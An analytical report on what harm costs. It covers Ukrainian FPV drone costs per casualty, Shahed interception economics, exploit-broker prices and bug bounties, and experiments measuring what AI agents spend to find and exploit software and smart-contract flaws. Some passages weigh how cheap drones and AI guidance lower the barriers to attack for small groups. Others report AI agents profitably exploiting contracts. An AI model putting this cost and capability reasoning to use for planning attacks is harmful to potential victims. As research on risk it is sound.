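China has required export licences for some drones and parts since September 2023, but goods can still be shipped through other countries. In 2024 Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 Chinese drones weighing up to 7 kg, which was 98% of its imports in that class, according to *Game of drones*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had halted deliveries. OSW found no sign of a halt in the customs data, because most of the drones arrive through other countries. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine rose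 from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. Each middleman presumably raises the price, but these totals don't show by how much.

### Attack drones at about $400

The main drone in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video headset and that usually flies only one attack. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the price at $300 to $400. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, gives a similar price for July 2026. Heavier models cost more. Defence Blog's *Russian analysis compares tank cost to FPV drone swarms* describes an analysis that uses a price of $1,200, and the 117 drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 cost about $1,000 each. Long-range drones cost $110,000 to $300,000, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones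 really cost*.

Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts output for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. Annual output doubled more than nine times between 2022 and 2025, and cumulative output must have doubled about as many times. If drones had the 20% learning rate of solar panels, their price would have fallen by almost 90% under Wright's law. But press reports in 2023 already gave prices of $400 to $500.

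One explanation is that Ukraine's output is the wrong quantity to count. Just Security reports that almost 89% of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components. Factories were making motors, batteries and small cameras for hobbyists and phone makers long before the war, so most of the learning may have happened by 2022. The product being priced also changes, because manufacturers keep modifying their drones to cope with Russian jamming. And the price on delivery can be well below the cost of a working drone, because some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive.

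Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026) warns manufacturers that the drone with the lowest unit price rarely has the lowest cost per success. If a $400 drone succeeds one time in five, each success costs $2,000. A $600 drone that succeeds two times in five costs $1,500 per success, so it is the better buy despite a 50% higher unit price.

### The cost of a casualty

Ukraine's armed forces also publish figures much closer to the cost of causing harm. In March 2026 Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told The Economist that killing or disabling one Russian soldier cost $878 in materiel (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). The TechLetters newsletter article *Scaling to autonomous war drones* compares figures of $878 to $1,000 for 2026 with an estimate of about $1,650 for 2024, but gives no source for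 the 2024 estimate.

A fall from $1,650 to $878 in two years implies a halving time of about 2.2 years, or 2.8 years if the end point is $1,000. Four more years at these rates would bring the cost to between $250 and $370 in 2030. TechLetters gives a similar range of $270 to $400 but calls this an aggressive scenario. It describes $500 to $900 as more realistic because Russia will respond with jamming, netting, dispersal and anti-drone systems. It adds that highly autonomous drones might push the cost down to between $100 and $250, though probably not for long.

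The two end points may not measure the same thing. In a December 2024 interview, Ukrinform's *Robert “Magyar” Browdy* (2024), Brovdi put the cost per target hit with an FPV drone at $1,500, but his targets included vehicles and antennas as well as soldiers. The interview also gives the price of one drone as $3,000. At the 22% success rate he quoted, that would make each hit cost about $13,600, and a cost of $1,500 per hit would require a drone price of $330. A misplaced digit seems likely. Because the trend rests on only two numbers, a similar error in either one could change it substantially.

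The cost also shows little sign of having fallen during 2026. The Unmanned Systems Forces put it at $882 in early May, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Drone Strategy Leaves Russia Losing More Troops Than It Can Replace*. In June, Brovdi gave an average of $918 over the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026).

If the May figure was also an average since the previous June, the cost per casualty was rising. Khomenko reports 90,470 verified strikes on personnel in the first eleven months, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) gives the total after twelve. Multiplying each count by its average cost gives about $79.8 million and $93.6 million, so the last 11,500 or so casualties would have cost around $1,200 each. The two averages may cover different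 periods, which would make this calculation invalid, but in either case the figures don't support a halving of the cost every 2.2 years.

### Who counts, and what they count

Brovdi has an interest in a low figure, since his forces compete with other branches for money and recruits, but his casualty count is based on recorded hits. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), units record every hit on video in DELTA, a military computer system, and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verifies it. By this method the ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026.

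The verifiers work for the side that did the shooting, and a video can't always show how badly someone is hurt. A minor wound and a death each count once, and a wounded soldier who recovers and returns to the front might be counted again. Units also earn points for verified hits, which they exchange for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to film everything and to interpret doubtful footage generously. On the other hand, Brovdi says the true toll is higher because his pilots count only verified losses (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*).

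The points can change the cost per casualty even when the technology stays the same. In autumn 2025, Ukrainian officials doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Crews who had been hunting trucks then had more reason to target infantry. If a crew gets better at hitting soldiers through daily practice, the cost per casualty falls, but the army may destroy fewer trucks as a result.

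### What the $878 leaves out

Brovdi's figure covers only materiel, and apparently not all of it. His forces flew 1.7 million sorties in the year to June 2026. Dividing $93.6 million by 1.7 million gives $55 per sortie, a fraction of the price of one FPV drone. Reusable drones flew many of the sorties, and the figure presumably includes only missions against soldiers, who made up about 28% of the targets hit. If 28% of the sorties were aimed at soldiers, each cost about $194, which is at least plausible.

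Other Ukrainian figures are higher, and they tend to rise as they include more costs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mission Control data* put the cost of one casualty at $3,032 in June, more than three times Brovdi's average, without listing the costs included. An officer of the Khartiia brigade said that killing one infantryman cost up to $5,000 on average, according to dev.ua's *It costs up to $5,000 to kill one Russian infantryman*. The highest estimate from a single unit is $20,000. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024), the unit's commander told visiting American writers in 2024 that $100 million would kehis drone unit in the field for a year and pay for 5,000 lethal strikes. He was asking for money, so he had no reason to exaggerate the cost. The $5,000 and $20,000 figures are per death and would be lower per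 casualty.

National spending gives an even higher figure. Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth $7.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (2026). The defence ministry counted about 181,000 casualties from drones in the same period, or roughly $41,000 in contracts per casualty. This overstates the cost because the contracts also cover drones that scout, carry supplies and hit refineries, and many of the drones will arrive after those six months. But it also leaves out wages. As with the September 11 attacks, the estimated cost varies by a factor of dozens depending on what is included.

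Labour is probably the largest omission. The average strike crew in Ukraine's forces has about three confirmed hits a month, according to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*. If a crew has three members who each cost the army $3,000 a month, labour adds $3,000 to the cost of each hit. Brovdi's own crews would need several times the average number of hits for labour to become a minor part of that cost.

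Pilots also need training. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told dev.ua that a good pilot needs at least 100 flights, and put the cost at 5 million hryvnias (about $120,000). His figure seems to assume that every flight loses a drone, so it may be too high. If such a pilot then hits 100 soldiers, the training adds $1,200 per casualty, more than the entire $878.

Brovdi describes his force as an "ecosystem" of 15 functions, including surveillance, jamming and explosives production, and says that "a whole machine must work" for one pilot to make a kill, according to DroneXL. In the Ukrinform interview he said that a reconnaissance crew needs more than 75 different pieces of equipment. Some of these last for years and serve thousands of missions, so they may add little to an army's cost per casualty, but someone planning a single attack would have to pay for them all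 at once.

### Success rates and adaptation

A higher success rate alone could explain the fall from $1,650 to $878 per hit. If each drone costs $400, the cost per hit is $1,650 when about 24% of drones succeed and $878 when about 46% do. Brovdi put the usual range at 20% to 40% in late 2024, so an improvement of this size in a well-run force is believable. If it explains the trend, the trend can't go on for long. Even if every drone hit a soldier, the cost per soldier hit would be $400. It could reach the $270 extrapolated for 2030 only if drones became cheaper or each one hit more than one soldier.

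Success rates can also fall. OSW cites estimates that 60% to 80% of FPV strikes still failed to destroy their targets in 2025, and that jamming neutralized up to 75% of all drones the two sides used in 2024. Both sides have since adopted jamming-resistant drones, which cost more.

Russia has changed its behaviour as well as its equipment. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Russian forces pulled vehicles back from the front because drones destroyed them so quickly, and began relying on small groups of infantry. RBC-Ukraine reports that assaults used to involve groups of 30 to 50. A drone that could once have hit several people can now hit only one or two. But soldiers on foot have to travel further under observation. OSW described a drone-dominated zone 10 to 15 km deep in 2025, and by May 2026 Brovdi put the depth at 25 km on each side of the front, according to LB.ua's *A 25-km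 exclusion zone on both sides* (2026).

Judging by the monthly casualty counts, adaptation seems to have kept pace so far. The counts ranged from about 26,000 to 34,000 between January and September 2026 with no clear upward trend, although Ukraine made more than twice as many FPV drones that year as the year before. Ukraine therefore seems to be using more drones per casualty, though some of the extra drones may be in storage or have gone to other targets.

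If Russia stopped sending soldiers forward, there would be few casualties and each would cost a great deal, even though the drones would have achieved what Ukraine wanted. TechLetters similarly argues that the measure loses its meaning. The cost of causing harm is informative only while the people targeted behave as they did when it was measured.

### Long-range drones and the cost of stopping them

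Russia's best-known long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now makes itself and uses mainly against cities, power stations and factories. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, analysed Ukrainian air force reports of more than 14,700 one-way attack drones launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90% failed to reach their targets, so at $35,000 per drone, Russia spent around $350,000 per target struck, compared with about $1 million for its most cost-effective missile.

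The $35,000 is a judgement. CSIS found estimates from $20,000 to $80,000 and chose a number near the bottom because Russia had simplified the drone and expanded production. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service cites reports of $48,800 for one made in Russia. Imported drones cost far more, and The Odessa Journal's *The morning attack on Ukraine cost Russia nearly $1.3 billion* uses an average of $193,000. With one in ten getting through, these imply:

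| Cost of one Shahed | Cost per target struck |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200,000 |
| $35,000 | $350,000 |
| $48,800 | $488,000 |
| $80,000 | $800,000 |
| $193,000 | $1,930,000 |

At the import price, the cheap drone would cost almost twice as much per target as the missile. Accounting for decoys would lower the drone's cost per target, because the air force data don't separate real Shaheds from the cheaper dummies that Russia launches alongside them. If 50 of 100 launches were dummies at $5,000 each, and ten real drones still got through, the cost per target would drop from $350,000 to $200,000.

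The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. A missile carries a much heavier warhead, and CSIS found that missiles cost far less per pound of explosive delivered. A target struck can be a power transformer or a garden shed, so the $350,000 figure doesn't measure the cost of doing a given amount of harm. Counting targets struck also leaves out some of what Russia gains from the attacks, such as millions of people spending the night in shelters and defenders using up missiles on drones.

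The cost-exchange ratio usually measures that last effect. It is the defender's cost of stopping a weapon divided by the attacker's cost of sending it, so a ratio above one means the defender spends more. In January 2023 a Ukrainian consultant estimated that shooting down a drone with a missile cost up to seven times as much as launching it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NYT* (2023). Just Security prices a Patriot missile at more than $3 million, so firing one at a $50,000 Shahed gives a ratio of at least 60.

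Ukraine responded by building another cheap drone, the Sting, which intercepts Shaheds. It costs about $2,500, or one-twentieth as much as a Shahed. Even if it took five Stings to stop one Shahed, Ukraine would spend only a quarter as much as Russia. Just Security reports that interceptor drones accounted for 70% of Shahed kills in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

The number of interceptors a defender can get matters as much as their price. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in 2025, while Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones. No budget could have closed that gap with missiles. By early 2026, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day. In May, a heavy month, Russia launched 7,717 long-range drones and missiles, or about 250 a day, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. That is up to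 about four interceptors for each drone or missile, although they are of little use against ballistic missiles. Drones may therefore meet a condition in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which rising investment favours defence only if the defender can come close to covering every point.

The ratio is a poor guide to whether a particular drone is worth intercepting, because it ignores the value of what the drone would have hit. Spending $1 million to save a $10 million transformer from a $35,000 drone is worthwhile if no cheaper defence is available. A bad ratio means only that the attacker may be able to keep up the exchange for longer than the defender.

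### From armies to individuals

An individual could buy a drone for about what Ukraine pays, but very little else in the $878 average would apply to them. An army has a supply chain for explosives, a surveillance network to find targets and a school to train pilots, and the police are not trying to stop it. It also spreads its costs over about 100,000 casualties a year and has already discarded hundreds of failed designs, whereas an amateur would have to succeed within the first few tries.

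Civilians don't have jammers or nets and aren't watching the sky, so a single drone flight might be more likely to succeed against them than against soldiers at the front. A drone also lets the attacker stay at a distance, which could lower the risk of arrest at the scene. But most terrorist plots already cost less than $10,000, so a $400 weapon would not enable many people who previously couldn't afford an attack.

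Islamic State used small commercial drones to drop munitions on Iraqi forces around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, when it governed a large territory and could run its own workshops. In 2018 plotters flew two drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in Caracas. The explosions injured several soldiers and killed nobody. The plotters had money and helpers, and the drones were openly sold.

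Mexico has better data on drone attacks by criminal groups. Its defence ministry counted 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. Imitation is a more likely cause than falling prices, because camera drones didn't become fifty times cheaper in three years and drug cartels could have afforded them long before. Once one group had shown that the method worked, its rivals copied it and hired people who knew how to use it. A forecaster tracking quadcopter prices would have had no warning of the increase.

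AI could reduce the skill that drone pilots need. An FPV pilot steers by hand until impact, which is why Fedorenko wants 100 practice flights. Ukrainian designers have been working on software that recognizes a target in the camera image and guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. As of October 2025, OSW judged that the software needed more development before wide use. Poor video made targets hard to identify, and the software could not reliably pick out a vehicle's weak point.

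Software of this kind lets buyers purchase a component in place of part of a pilot's training. If it cut the necessary practice from 100 flights to 20, and training costs fell in proportion, Fedorenko's figure of $120,000 per pilot would fall to $24,000. It might also raise the success rate and so lower the cost per hit. An army with thousands of pilots to train would save the most money, but a small group would gain piloting ability that was hard to buy before, since it has no school and every practice flight risks attracting attention.

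Consumer drones have already gone through a milder version of this change. The first Phantom used satellite positioning to hover in place when its owner let go of the controls, so a beginner could fly it on the first afternoon, while older model helicopters took months to learn. That made flying easy but didn't change the other requirements for an attack, including explosives, a target and the willingness to attack it. Automatic guidance would remove one more requirement, but the battlefield figures don't measure how many people are held back mainly by a lack of piloting skill.

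## What brokers and vendors pay for software flaws

DNA and camera drones have become cheaper, but the best-known prices for software flaws have risen severalfold in a decade. These prices come from two separate markets. Brokers buy exploits in secret and resell them, mainly to governments and spyware companies, without telling the software's maker. Companies such as Google and Apple run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws so that the company can fix them. A researcher can rarely sell the same flaw in both markets, because an exploit loses most of its value to a broker's customers once the flaw is fixed.

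### A decade of iPhone prices

The longest price record is for taking over an iPhone remotely. On a modern phone this usually takes an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence to get past successive layers of protection. A zero-click chain works without any action by the phone's owner, while a one-click chain requires the owner to do something, such as open a link.

The offers below come from eWeek's *Demand for Zero-Day Flaws Drives Bug Bounties to Exceed $1 Million*, Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, a 2023 SecurityWeek article, and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

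| Date | Broker | Top offer for an iPhone compromise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million |
| Before January 2019 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million |

Crowdfense's own offers rose from $3 million to $7 million in five years, doubling about every four years. Starting from Zerodium's $2 million instead gives a doubling time of about three years. Crowdfense's $7 million offer has not changed since 2024, when it also offered up to $5 million for an Android phone, $2 million to $3 million for the Chrome browser and $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message.

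Nobody publishes what brokers actually pay. The head of Operation Zero, a Russian firm, said in 2023 that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public price lists showed. Other brokers may advertise more than they can pay. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) describes a startup that advertises payouts of $10,000 to $7 million. Two men with fraud convictions run it, and it has no visible direct contracts with the US government. A broker can advertise a very high price at little risk because it pays only if someone delivers the flaw it requested.

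Advertised prices can also fall. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the market was "flooded" because so many researchers had turned to the iPhone, and that Zerodium had begun to refuse some exploits, according to 9to5Mac (2019).

### Reports, confirmed flaws and working chains

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that people use the word "bug" for several products with very different prices. A candidate report is a possible flaw flagged by a model or another tool. An accepted vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maintainers have confirmed as a security problem. An exploit chain combines flaws and techniques to give an attacker access or control under realistic conditions.

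Most of the work is in turning an initial finding into a finished exploit chain. An input that crashes a program may give an attacker nothing useful, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-protected one. Crowdfense's $7 million price is for a finished chain, so it would not necessarily change if the AI runs that produce candidate reports became cheaper.

Pesoli and colleagues also distinguish an exploit's price from its production cost. The cost of making an exploit limits how many people will supply one, but the price also depends on how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, what legal risks it carries and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to achieve the same goal. A broker's price list is therefore poor evidence of what an exploit chain costs to make.

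### Why prices rose while tools improved

Part of the explanation is that the targets became harder to attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of zero-days that attackers used in 2025, reports that several exploit chains discovered that year used three or more flaws. If each flaw cost half as much to find but attacking a phone required three times as many, the total cost of finding them would still rise by 50%.

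Buyers also pay for reliability. During the 2019 glut, Crowdfense's director told Vice that more iPhone exploit chains were on the market but "not all of them are 'intelligence-grade'". Reliability matters to a spy agency because an exploit that crashes the target's phone may reveal the operation.

The top of the market has few buyers, so prices there depend heavily on what a few governments want. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* suggests that governments were paying more because they kept encountering locked phones and wanted to read private messages. Another wealthy agency entering the market could raise prices even if exploit chains cost no more to build.

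Exclusivity may matter most. An exploit is valuable while few people know about the flaw, and loses most of its value once the maker has fixed it and users have updated. The main historical evidence on how long flaws stay secret is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which they obtained from a private research group. The flaws remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, and in a typical year outsiders found about 5.7% of those in a stockpile. Turning a flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

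At that average lifetime, a $7 million exploit would cost about $1 million per year of access. But an exploit that chains several flaws together stops working when the maker fixes any one of them. If flaws disappeared independently and at a constant rate, a chain of three would last only 2.3 years on average, and the cost would be about $3 million per year.

These lifetimes predate AI tools that search for flaws. Claudia d'Antoine of the New York security firm Margin Research coined the term "half-day" for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, but that a buyer must expect to be short-lived because AI models examine the software so closely. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) adds that the buyer may not be the only one who has it. Someone willing to pay $3 million per year of access should offer only $750,000 for a chain that will probably last three months, even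 if it was as hard to build as one that lasts a year.

### What software companies pay

Google paid $17.1 million in bounties to 747 researchers in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*, compared with $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* calls the 2025 total an all-time high. At Crowdfense's top price, that total would have bought two iPhone exploit chains. The average per researcher rose 28%, from about $17,900 to $22,900. This doesn't show that Google paid more per flaw, because the average also rises when each researcher reports more flaws.

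Chrome offers a closer comparison between the two markets. In 2025 Google paid $250,000 for exploit chains that broke out of the browser's sandbox, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Crowdfense advertised a price 8 to 12 times as high. Some of that gap reflects the value of secrecy, and some reflects extra work. A bounty hunter only has to show Google that the flaw is serious, while a broker's customer needs an exploit that works reliably and without detection.

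Vendors have also raised their top rewards. In October 2025 Apple doubled its maximum for a zero-click chain to $2 million and raised its one-click maximum from $250,000 to $1 million, which matched Zerodium's offer after the 2019 cut. In April 2026 Google began offering up to $1.5 million for a zero-click takeover of its Pixel phones that reaches the security chip and persists on the device. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* quotes the company as favouring flaws that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find".

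Google cut other rewards at the same time. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* links the changes to a flood of AI-generated reports. By early October, Google had stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). About a week later, news broke that Google was quadrupling its base rewards for memory-safety flaws in Chrome (mistakes in how the browser handles memory). *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as a partial retreat from the earlier cuts.

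Pesoli and colleagues had predicted in May that weak reports would lose value and well-documented ones would gain it. The Pixel reward and the freeze fit that prediction. The Chrome reversal is harder to interpret. Google may have found complex memory flaws scarcer than it had expected, or it may have wanted to buy as many as possible before attackers found them.

### Has valuable discovery become cheap?

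In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells AI-based flaw discovery, argues that prices show AI has not turned discovery into a commodity. If it had, he says, the new supply would have pushed prices down. He accepts that shallow flaws have become easy to find. But people who use the same few public models find the same flaws, he argues, so those findings are not exclusive, and flaws that only one party can find become more valuable.

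The argument is plausible, but his price series doesn't test it. The $7 million to $9 million he gives as today's top prices matches Crowdfense's list from 2024, so almost all of the increase came before the AI systems that found flaws in large numbers in 2026. He also exaggerates the rise. He writes that brokers paid tens of thousands of dollars for serious exploits a decade ago, but Zerodium was already offering $1 million in 2015.

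The opposite view is that broker lists are out of date. Crowdfense went five years between the two lists in the table, and AI tools have changed a lot since the second. In October 2026 the security company XBOW reportedly used a public OpenAI model to help build a working three-flaw Chrome chain in six days. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws. For a hypothetical team of five specialists paid $5,000 a day each, six days of labour would cost $150,000, a small fraction of the $2 million to $3 million on Crowdfense's list. A single success doesn't show how many attempts fail, but it makes it hard to treat the 2024 price as an estimate of what such a chain costs to build now.

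Top prices also apply only to the hardest targets. A new iPhone exploit chain works on fully updated phones, but many people run older software. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to a criminal operation that attacks out-of-date iPhones with exploit kits of the quality that states use. The criminals did not write the kits themselves. What they paid is unknown, but they did not need to buy a new chain at top prices.

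Even a buyer who pays the highest prices can spread the cost over many victims. A spyware company that pays $7 million for an exploit chain and uses it on 700 phones has spent $10,000 per phone. Its customers can then use exploits that they could not have built or bought outright. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to such companies than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking zero-days.

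New price lists would help show whether finding valuable flaws has become cheaper. If brokers cut their offers for a zero-click chain on the newest iPhone and began turning sellers away, as Zerodium did in 2019, supply would have outgrown demand even for the hardest target. If offers held steady or rose after capable models had been available to anyone for a year or two, Vlcek's case would be much stronger. If prices for easier targets, such as office routers, collapsed while the iPhone price stayed high, the highest prices would be a poor guide to the rest of the market.

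The price per expected month of use would be a better measure of falling costs than the sale price, because exploits are also worth less when they stop working sooner. An exploit chain that sells for half as much but lasts half as long is no cheaper for someone who needs continuous access.

### Zero-days in real attacks

Cheaper discovery should increase the number of zero-days in use as well as lower their price. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in business software and equipment, and fewer than 10% were in browsers. Google's researchers think stronger browser defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. The count covers only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed.

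*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August 2026, up from 8 in 2025, citing Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The security company Forescout counted 54 in the first half of the year, or 9 a month. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google said in May that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, and that the company might have stopped them before they could carry out a mass attack.

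An increase from 8 to 11 a month is small compared with the growth in disclosed flaws, which doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, which counts more broadly, found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools had discovered (1.3%), about the same as its rate for all flaws (1.4%).

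Much of the growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public, known as n-days. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly 3 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and public announcements, then attacking organisations that have not yet updated. These attackers don't need a broker, so even an accurate record of zero-day prices would not show the fall in their costs.

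## Experiments that price AI vulnerability discovery

Brokers' offers reflect secrecy and demand as well as the work of finding a flaw. Since 2025, researchers have measured the cost of that work more directly by having AI systems search software and recording the total spent. The totals are mostly modest, but the unit cost depends on whether the total is divided by runs, reports, flaws or working exploits. In one experiment, these unit costs differ by a factor of more than 1,400.

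### DARPA's $152

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched for them for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per "competition task".

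*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, a set of slides by Carney, the programme's manager, gives $152 as the cost per success. A success could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking several of these, so one flaw could produce several successes. The figure is therefore not a cost per flaw, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gave it as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability.

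The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 per planted flaw found and $8,300 per planted flaw patched. These figures overstate what a single buyer would pay, because all seven teams were paying to search the same code. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) breaks the spending down by team. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent $103,300 and submitted 43 valid proofs, at about $2,400 each. Theori, which came third, spent $31,800 and submitted about 34, at roughly $940 each.

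DARPA's $152 average is hard to reproduce from the same data. At that rate, $359,000 would buy about 2,360 successes, but the counts in *SoK*, which exclude duplicates, imply only about 430 correct submissions, at more than $800 each. DARPA's average therefore probably includes duplicates; one team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

AI also accounts for only some of the discoveries. Zhang and colleagues later ran conventional fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes, and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. Six of the seven teams found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, mostly thanks to language models.

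### Smart contracts at $1.22 or $1,738

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and moves it according to fixed rules. A flaw in one can let a thief take money directly, so it is unusually easy to value. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme and the research training programme MATS, introduced SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent had up to an hour to make a profit from each contract in a simulated copy of the blockchain. Ten models, with eight tries each, together solved 207 of the 405 and took $550 million in simulated funds.

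Some of those successes may have come from memory, since the thefts are public. The three best models together solved 19 of 34 thefts (56%) that happened after the models' training data ended, worth up to $4.6 million in simulated revenue. A year earlier, models had solved 2% and taken $5,000. Simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months.

But two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. Without them, the total would be about $370,000, and revenue would have doubled roughly every two months instead, assuming none of the original $5,000 came from those two. Xiao and colleagues also found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held and hardly at all on how complex the exploit was. A jump in revenue may therefore mean only that a model exploited one contract that held a lot of money.

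In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reran the test on 12 more recent thefts in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, took $35 million, and the doubling time for models since late 2025 had shortened to 0.7 months. But Mythos Preview solved all 12, so a later model could beat it on this set only by taking more money from the same flaws.

None of these revenue figures includes the cost of searching contracts that have no flaw. To estimate that cost, the SCONE-bench researchers ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They had started with 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain and kept those that met several conditions, including published source code and at least $1,000 in tradable funds. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476 and found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. The average run cost $1.22,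 and the cost per flaw was much higher:

cost per flaw = cost per run ÷ share of runs that find a flaw = $1.22 ÷ (2 ÷ 2,849) ≈ $1,738

The average flaw was worth $1,847, which left a profit of $109 per flaw. This shows that a scan can be profitable, but not that it reliably will be. If the agent had found only one flaw of average value, the scan would have lost about $1,600. Two discoveries are statistically compatible with a long-run average of about a quarter of a flaw to seven flaws per scan, so the true cost per flaw could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. The payoff also varied with the market, and one of the two flaws, worth about $2,500 at the time of the test, would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June.

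Nearly all the money went to the 2,847 runs that found nothing. An attacker who could rule out half the contracts in advance, while keeping the two flawed ones, would cut the cost per flaw to $869. A chart of the price per scan would not show that improvement if each run still cost $1.22.

### The $50 run

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, though the researchers acknowledge that this number makes sense only in hindsight.

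Nobody could have known in advance which run would find that flaw. The average run cost at most $20, so $50 would have bought two or three runs, with about a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. The best estimate of the cost of finding the flaw is therefore the cost of the whole campaign, up to $20,000.

For a buyer who would be happy with any of the findings, the cost per finding is the $20,000 divided by the total number of findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding, excluding the cost of human review. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and also found several important flaws. But Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw they described in most detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

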